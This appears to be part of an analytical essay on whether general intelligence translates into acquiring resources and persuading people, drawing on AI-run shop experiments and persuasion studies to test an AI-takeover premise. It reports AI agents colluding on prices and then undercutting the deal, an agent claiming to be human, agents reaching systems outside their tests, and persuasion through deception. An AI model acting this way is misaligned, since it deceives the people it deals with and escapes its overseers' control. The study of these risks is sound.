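In another version of the test, several models run competing machines at the same location. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which could email each other under pseudonyms. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account, in which all three were buying drinks at $1.50 and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Like climbing the slide, the proposal earned nothing by itself and was useful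 only because of the move that followed, but it also depended on how two other agents would respond, which climbing the slide did not.

These results support part of the bridge premise. Current models can pursue a goal through a simulated year of varied work, and they are getting better at it. But mistakes in a vending business are easy to recover from. A model that orders too much in March can sell the surplus in April, and no supplier in the simulation is trying to shut the business down. The test therefore provides little evidence about how models would handle plans that a single failure would ruin.

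It is even weaker evidence about whether a high Υ brings the ability to plan and acquire resources. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra finish in the same order here as on ARC-AGI-3, as we would expect if the two skills were connected. But the gaps are very different in size. Claude Opus 4.6 made about half as much money as GPT-6 Astra, while its ARC-AGI-3 score was less than a hundredth of Astra's. The shared order could just reflect general progress, and ARC-AGI-3 is a poor stand-in for Υ.

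### Ability and opportunity

Better planning can't overcome the limits an environment places on resources. An agent's value in an environment μ can't exceed V*(μ), the highest value any agent could achieve there. The agent's ability determines how close it comes to V*(μ), but V*(μ) itself depends only on the environment.

Suppose the environment is our world, the agent starts with access to one computer terminal, and its reward is 1 if it gains control of a large shipping company and 0 otherwise. V* is then the chance that the best possible agent would succeed from that terminal. If that chance is one in a thousand, even an agent that makes no mistakes will fail 999 times out of 1,000. An agent that starts with a bank account and a lawyer is in a different environment, which may have a much higher V*. We can't work out V* in either environment from an agent's Υ.

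Υ does reward the *use* of resources. Imagine an environment that gives the agent one seed. The agent can eat its seeds at any time for a reward of 2⁻²⁰ each, or plant them to double their number, up to 20 times. An agent that eats the first seed at once gets a reward of about a millionth. One that plants all its seeds 20 times ends up with about a million, and eating them brings the full reward of 1. This environment has a short program, so any agent with a very high Υ on an ordinary reference machine will probably be good at this sort of investment. But the agent is given the seed and the soil, and it doesn't have to protect the crop from anyone.

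The vending machine has the same limitation. A brilliant shopkeeper might do better than $63,000, but one machine has a limited number of customers, so even the best pricing would not earn a billion dollars.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, similarly distinguish capability from power. They consider "superintelligence" incoherent once one separates the two, and they argue that people are powerful because of their tools, not their raw intelligence. A person born 50,000 years ago, with much the same brain as ours, could not have flown across an ocean. On this view, people can control a capable machine partly by limiting what it can reach. The measures they list include monitoring, circuit breakers and "least privilege" (giving a system only the access its job requires).

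The distinction seems right at any given moment, but it is less reassuring over a longer period. People invented aircraft by using earlier tools to make later ones, and intelligence played a large part in that. Whether a machine could do something similar depends on what it starts with, how long each step takes and who can stop it.

Genewein and colleagues, whose report is mostly about how far AI might surpass people, insist that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. Several of the limits they list apply directly to acquiring resources:

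- **Real time.** The physical world runs at its own speed. An experiment on an organism, an economy or a society takes as long as it takes, unless a simulation can replace it with enough precision.
- **Physical manipulation.** Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter are impossible to make with finite resources.
- **Ignorance.** Knowledge is incomplete and measurements have finite precision, which limits how well any agent can predict or control events.

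They also list the laws of physics, such as the speed of light, and the limits of computation and logic. Elsewhere they point out that an AI's interfaces with the world and legal and regulatory constraints will matter greatly.

Waiting for real-world events limits how much faster thinking can speed up a plan. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, each requiring an hour of thought and then a day's wait for a reply, a delivery or a bank transfer. The plan takes about 104 days. An agent that thinks a thousand times faster still needs a little over 100 days. Running many copies would let it pursue many such plans at once, but each would take just as long.

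Genewein and colleagues add that their list of limits doesn't make it easy to tell whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing. Building a factory takes time and energy, for instance, but people still build factories. The limits rule out instant or unlimited power, but a takeover might not require either.

### What the shopkeepers were given

Experiments with real shops show which resources agents can handle and which they have had to get from people. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent named Claudius, based on the company's Claude models, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. The shop lost money in the first phase. Staff talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual items, but Anthropic concluded that it would not hire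 the agent to run such a business.

For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs used newer models and better tools, including an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most effective changes was requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times before quoting them to customers. A second agent, acting as chief executive, may have done more harm than good. After it was added, discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Customers had also begun to tire of pressing for deals, so the improvement came from the software, the procedures and the customers as well as the models.

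The shop still depended on people. Claudius could not make payments, so a human had to approve every purchase. Humans also delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. The agents were about to agree to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance when a member of staff told them that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire a security officer at $10 an hour, although Claudius had no authority to employ anyone and the pay was below California's minimum wage.

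A version at the Wall Street Journal started with $1,000, and its purchases included a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt.

Andon Labs then gave an agent much more to work with. In April 2026 it opened a boutique in San Francisco under an agent called Luna, which also ran on a Claude model. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) and SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) describe how the work was divided:

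| Resource | What the agent did | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Chose what to buy | $100,000 and a corporate credit card |
| Premises | Planned the interior and the stock | A three-year lease at $7,500 a month |
| Staff | Advertised, interviewed and chose two employees | Formal employment and guaranteed pay |
| Permission to trade | Struggled with some of the permits | Help with legal matters |

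Luna failed to schedule anyone for opening day, but got one employee to come in at the last minute. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the agent forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Five months after the opening, Slashdot's summary of a visit by the news site SFGATE described a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. A café in Stockholm seems to have started better. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes the agent there, which received a lease, a budget and full operational authority.

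Judging the agents by profit alone would be unfair, because many new shops run by people lose money and the founders never expected the boutique to make much. The table is more informative. It shows that the agent did much of the work that requires judgement, while any power it had over people or things came from a company with a bank account and legal standing.

### One step at a time

People who worry about AI takeover can reply that a capable system doesn't need to start with resources, because it can acquire them gradually. It might earn a little money online, rent computers with it, pay people to do physical work, and use what it gains at each step to get more. None of these steps requires much power, though some would require persuading people, which is a separate capability.

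AI agents have already done parts of this. Fortune (2026) reports that when the café needed a barista, the lead agent posted the job, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. The agent couldn't make coffee itself, but it had a budget to hire someone who could. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a similar arrangement a year earlier, in which the agents for seven real vending machines could ask the company's staff to place orders and restock shelves for a fee.

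Owners also have a reason to give an agent more access, since it makes the agent more useful. A rule of least privilege is hard to maintain when the agent's job keeps growing. In December 2025 Anthropic was still withholding a payment interface from Claudius, but by April 2026 the company's partner had given Luna a corporate card.

AI agents can also gain access without permission. In several incidents in 2026, agents that companies were testing reached real computer systems outside the tests.

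Genewein and colleagues describe further advantages a machine would have over a human entrepreneur. It can make exact copies of itself, including everything it has learned, and the copies can share their experience almost immediately. They also expect the computing cost of running a given AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year if recent trends continue. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 million today would cost about $1,000 in five years, so a small income could support a very large workforce.

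Whether gradual growth leads to great power depends on what happens to the cost of each further step. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, examines a model from Bostrom's book in which a system's intelligence I grows at a rate equal to the effort that goes into improving it, divided by the resistance to improvement. If part of the effort comes from the system itself and the resistance is a constant k, then

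$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\alpha I + \beta}{k},$$

and intelligence grows exponentially. But if resistance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the growth rate levels off at a constant, and there is no explosion.

Benthall thinks resistance might well rise. A system can improve its predictions by calculating more accurately or more quickly, but accuracy has a maximum and the hardware limits speed. After that the system needs more hardware and better data, and how hard these are to get depends on its surroundings as well as its intelligence. He concedes that the argument is not decisive.

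The same reasoning applies to money. A thousand copies of GPT-6 Astra could run a thousand vending machines, but someone would have to supply the machines and a thousand places to put them, and the most profitable places would be taken first. But costs can fall as a business grows, because a large firm can borrow more cheaply than a small one and buy in bulk. We can't determine which effect is stronger from the model or from an agent's Υ.

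Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* is a more direct test, because in it AI models think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. The eight ventures below had made 11 sales between them and lost a total of $1,142:

| Business | Sales | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Santa Picked Up | 4 | −$177 |
| Rescheck Desk | 4 | −$134 |
| Same Day Funeral Programs | 2 | −$503 |
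| Translated by Tomorrow | 1 | −$104 |
| Tacky & Bright | 0 | −$95 |
| Jolly Take | 0 | −$81 |
| Shack Atlas | 0 | −$30 |
| Exhibit Volume | 0 | −$18 |

These figures are a snapshot, and spending $18 is hardly a test of a business. Still, the early results are all losses, while the best models in the Vending-Bench 2 simulation multiply their money many times over. Models in the simulation start with a machine, a location and passing customers, whereas here they also have to find the opportunity.

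The bridge premise for resources must be that an agent with a high Υ would find, from any starting point, a series of feasible steps to enough money, computers and legal or physical control, and would complete them before anyone stopped it. The experiments reasonably support the early steps, such as trading, hiring and managing a budget, at least when a company sets the agent up. This support comes from models trained on vast amounts of human text, and none of it comes from their Υ. There is much less support for the later steps. In San Francisco, the lease, the card and the payroll all belong to Andon Labs, which can cancel the card at any time.

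## Persuasion and dealing with other agents

Persuasion can make up for a lack of money, access or legal standing. For example, an agent that depends on a company's credit card is in a stronger position if it can persuade the company not to cancel the card. Bostrom and Carlsmith both list persuasion among the abilities that matter. It is also the ability we can infer least about from a high Υ, because it depends heavily on facts about particular people, languages and institutions.

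### Why general skill is not enough

Suppose an agent learns extremely well but knows nothing about people and can only type. It wants a guard to open a door. The phrase "please open" is one of about 5.6 × 10¹⁵ eleven-character strings made from 26 letters and a space. The agent can't pick it out by reasoning, because it is a historical accident that English speakers use those letters to ask for a door to be opened. It would have to learn English from the guard's replies before the guard lost patience, then find out what guards worry about, whom they answer to and which excuses they have heard before.

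Like skill at chess, skills that depend on particular facts about people barely affect Υ. Even if those facts filled only a kilobyte, which is far too low an estimate, the skills could add no more than about 10⁻²⁴⁰⁸ to Υ.

Some parts of dealing with others are much simpler. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Suppose the game repeats against an opponent that cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move. An agent that always defects gets 5 once and 1 from then on, while one that always cooperates gets 3 every time. (Legg and Hutter's cap on total reward means the payoffs have to shrink, but cooperating still beats constant defection if each round's payoffs are more than half the size of the previous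 round's.) The opponent's program is very short, so Υ does give noticeable credit for learning that cooperation can earn more reward. But an agent can learn this without learning what the guard would want in return for opening the door.

### What human text supplies

An agent can learn how to persuade people from what they have written, instead of working it all out for itself. Novels, sales manuals, court transcripts and online arguments are full of people trying to influence each other. A program that learns to predict the next word of an argument has to learn something about how people respond to what others tell them. A general learner trained on enough text might therefore become persuasive without any special training. Much of what a persuader needs to know has low conditional complexity given the text, meaning that it takes few additional bits to describe once the agent has the text.

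On this reply, much of the ability comes from the text rather than from a high Υ. The reply still matters for the takeover premise, because the AI models people build have all trained on huge amounts of human writing. However, text seldom records whether what someone said changed anyone's mind. A debate transcript, for example, doesn't usually include the audience's opinions before and after. It would take experiments to find out whether a model can learn persuasion from such records.

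### Champions and canvassers against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 online participants held 18,978 typed conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI model without being told which, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how much further opinions moved than in a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

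| Persuaders | Number | Average shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI models | 6 | about 12.9 |

The tournament started with 1,154 people, and roughly the best tenth went on to face the AI. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

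The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. After eight hours of coaching, they did about one point better than before, which could easily be chance, and they were still 4.1 points behind the AI in the same experiment. After allowing for chance, the analysis showed no sign that any of the 275 people in the first two experiments was better than the average AI model.

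In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with the control group, people gave 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser and 21.3 pence more after talking to Claude Opus 4.6. The conversations were typed, which probably suits a language model better than someone who raises money in person, so the result may not carry over to doorstep conversations.

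### Size, training or the amount of information

Much of the AI's lead seems to come from speed. The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words and replied in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.7 points in the debaters' favour to 1.6 in the AI's.

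The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims the AI made in each conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. That is only a correlation, and the limit changed message length, delay and the number of claims together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. But it does suggest that the models argued about as well per word as well-prepared champions, and were more persuasive because they said more. This does little to weaken the takeover premise, since nobody could count on a hostile AI to keep to such a limit.

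An earlier project had varied the models themselves. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. These were the main gains:

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in the initial training | 1.59 |
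| A later version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.50 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Picking replies with a reward model (open models) | 2.32 |
| Picking replies with a reward model (commercial models) | 0.63 |
| Further training on conversations that had worked | 0.26 (could be chance) |
| Using information about the listener | 0.43 |

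The reward model was a second AI model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each possible reply would shift the listener's opinion. These conversations provided a record of what changed people's minds, which ordinary text lacks. The system wrote at least twelve replies at each turn and sent the one with the best prediction. With the reward model's help, a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, went from about 6 points to about 9, level with a version of GPT-4o whose initial training had used around fifty times as much computation.

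Of the changes in the table, more computation is the closest to an increase in general ability, since a larger model with similar training is usually better at most things. More computation did make models more persuasive, but the link was not reliable among the commercial models, which their developers had trained further in different ways. The two versions of GPT-4o differed in persuasiveness by more than Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation. A system can therefore match a far more capable one at persuasion if someone trains it for that purpose.

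None of this shows that general ability is unnecessary. Even the smallest model in the project had trained on 2.4 trillion tokens of text. All 19 models had the facts about language and people that the agent at the guard's door lacks, so comparing them can't show how much a general learner could do without those facts.

Information-heavy arguments persuade people, but the evidence doesn't suggest that an AI's arguments have to be accurate to work. Telling the later GPT-4o to use facts lowered the share of its claims that were accurate from 78 to 62 per cent. Telling a model to invent information made it no more persuasive, so inaccuracy doesn't seem to be what made the arguments work. It may not have weakened them either, because in the 2026 experiments the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether listeners felt that their partner had lied or made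 things up.

### From a changed opinion to lasting help

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. They think human persuaders are already close to the limit, because so much of the outcome is beyond any persuader's control. They also criticise tests in which people lose nothing by changing their minds, or lose only a £20 bonus that goes to charity, since people often give to charity anyway.

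By that standard, the 2026 experiments don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor. People give up nothing by agreeing with a policy proposal, and £1 is even less than £20. Narayanan and Kapoor also say it isn't clear how much allowance to make for minor human limitations such as impatience. Slow typing looks like another such limitation, and the AI's lead vanished when it had to type slowly too. But the unrestricted AI moved opinions about one and a half times as far as the debaters did, so trained people weren't close to the limit of how much a typed conversation can change opinions.

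The condition about self-interest also offers less protection than it appears to. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues found that people earned less when an AI steered them towards incorrect answers. Those people acted against their own interests, presumably because they believed the answers were right. Similarly, a guard who would never knowingly betray his employer might open the door if he thought the building was on fire. A takeover could involve a lot of this kind of deception.

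Deception works best when one action is enough, because the guard will soon find out that there is no fire. A takeover would also need people who keep helping for months despite second thoughts and objections from coworkers, and there is much weaker evidence that an AI could persuade people to do that. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on people who answered policy questions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

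One short conversation is a poor model of a long relationship, though, and the experiments don't show whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect. The online essay *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that people should have evolved to resist influence on important matters from brief contact with someone they have no reason to trust. It adds that friends and partners probably influence people far more, so AI could have a very large effect without superhuman skill if people spend a lot of time with it.

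*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* goes further. It argues that trusting the AI will be in people's interest, and that the danger is the occasional piece of advice that serves another purpose without their noticing, rather than a salesman's pitch. An adviser who has been right about a company's accounts for two years can get a payment approved without making 37 factual claims. Earned trust seems the more plausible route to lasting influence, but a 14-minute conversation between strangers can't test it.

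An agent could also look for the few people who are easiest to persuade. Suppose, for illustration, that one guard in a hundred would open the door. An agent that approaches 200 guards has an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one who would. But if each refusal carries a 2 per cent chance that the guard reports the attempt and ends it, the agent's chance of success is only about one in three, even if it can approach unlimited guards. Persuading strangers is much safer when failure has no consequences, as in the experiments.

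Nobody in the experiments argued the other side during the conversation, either. An AI trying to take power would face opponents who could warn people about it and might have equally persuasive models of their own.

Winning people over once may also not be enough because they can change their minds. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that an arrangement between people works only as long as they accept it. If they come to see it as illegitimate, they resist it, work around it or leave. Paying people can replace some of the persuasion, as it did when the agent Luna hired staff for its boutique, but employees can also refuse an order or resign.

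### When the other agent is as capable

People respond to what they expect an agent to do, so an agent that deals with them has to predict people who are also predicting it. This causes a formal problem for AIXI, which considers only computable environments. AIXI itself is uncomputable, so it assigns a starting probability of zero to any world that contains a second AIXI, and no evidence can raise that probability.

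The circularity remains even when the agents are computable. If two programs each predict the other by simulating it in full, each simulation must contain a simulation of the program running it, and so on without end.

Υ leaves out only opponents that no computer could run, so it still covers every AI system that people can build and, if physics is computable, every human being. The omission is more serious for AIXI as a theory of ideal behaviour, because the theory can't describe what happens when two ideal agents interact.

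Meulemans and colleagues fill this gap by removing the boundary between the agent and its environment. Their agent considers whole "universes" that include the agent itself, and it predicts its own actions as well as its observations. To avoid an endless circle of predictions, they use a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same device. It answers at random when any definite answer would contradict itself. With this oracle, the agent can consider universes containing other agents as powerful as itself, and they can all predict each other consistently.

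An agent that predicts its own actions can treat its choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. Suppose two copies of an AI play one round of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. According to standard game theory, each should defect, since defecting earns more whatever the other does. Now suppose an agent believes there is a probability p that the other will make the same choice as it does. Its expected payoffs are then

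$$\text{cooperate: } 3p, \qquad \text{defect: } p + 5(1-p) = 5 - 4p,$$

so cooperating looks better whenever p is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. For an exact copy p is 1, and both cooperate. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is rational, because one player's choice doesn't *cause* the other's. Meulemans and colleagues defend it, and point out that an agent using Occam's razor should expect similar agents anyway. A universe with two agents of the same design has a shorter description than one with two unrelated designs.

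If the true universe is among those such agents consider, they provably settle into a pattern in which each responds nearly optimally to its own beliefs about the others. Those beliefs may still be wrong about what would happen if the agent acted differently. The theory may eventually help explain how copies of one AI system could work together without any agreement. It is less useful for understanding how an AI could persuade a guard, who isn't a copy of the AI and might not reason as it does. It also keeps the preference for simple universes, so it gives no extra weight to English or human institutions.

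### Are cooperative tasks already included?

Trivedi and colleagues have a different objection, which concerns real AI systems as well as ideal ones. They call an AI "solipsistic" if its designers treat the world as something that doesn't react to the AI, and treat other agents as patterns to predict. They cite Legg and Hutter's paper, among other works, for this approach. Trivedi and colleagues imagine a Friday evening in 2027 when competing AI systems book restaurant tables in San Francisco. The systems make phantom reservations to guarantee their users a seat, and the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Although every system does its own job perfectly, hundreds of people go without dinner while tables stand empty in fully booked restaurants.

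The more aggressively an agent exploits a pattern in people's behaviour, the more reason it gives them to change it. Trivedi and colleagues doubt that better prediction would be enough to solve this problem. There is no record of how people will react to a system more capable than any before it, and people who know that a system is predicting them can adapt to the prediction. The people affected may also insist on having a say in the outcome before they cooperate, and even a perfect forecast wouldn't give them one.

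Genewein and colleagues answer that the set of all computable tasks already includes changing environments and every computable cooperative task. In principle, then, maximising Legg and Hutter's score does not lead to a solipsistic superintelligence. In a footnote they concede that avoiding one in practice is an important problem, and that it will probably take more careful training and testing than today's mostly unchanging benchmarks. (The two papers are not as far apart as this exchange suggests, since Joel Leibo is an author of both.)

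Their reply is right about what the set contains. An environment in Legg and Hutter's sense can respond to everything the agent has done so far, so it can contain restaurants that start overbooking after too many phantom reservations. But it cannot respond to what the agent would do in situations that have not arisen. Real companies can learn this by testing a copy of a model before deciding whether to deal with it.

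The larger weakness is that an environment in the set may have almost no influence on the score. An agent could fail every task that involves cooperating with humans and lose almost none of its Υ, so "in principle" has to mean a score very close to the exact maximum, which no real system can reach. The Darwin-Wallace distribution would give more weight to social tasks, but not to tasks with humans in particular.

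The bridge premise for persuasion is that an agent with a high Υ can get particular people to make sacrifices, and to keep making them while others resist. The experiments support a much weaker claim, that models trained on human text can out-argue experts in a short typed conversation. To connect the premise to Υ, researchers would have to compare systems trained on the same text but with different general learning ability, and spend months tracking the people who talked to them. The comparison of model sizes comes closest so far, and in it a tenfold increase in computation moved opinions by less than two additional points.
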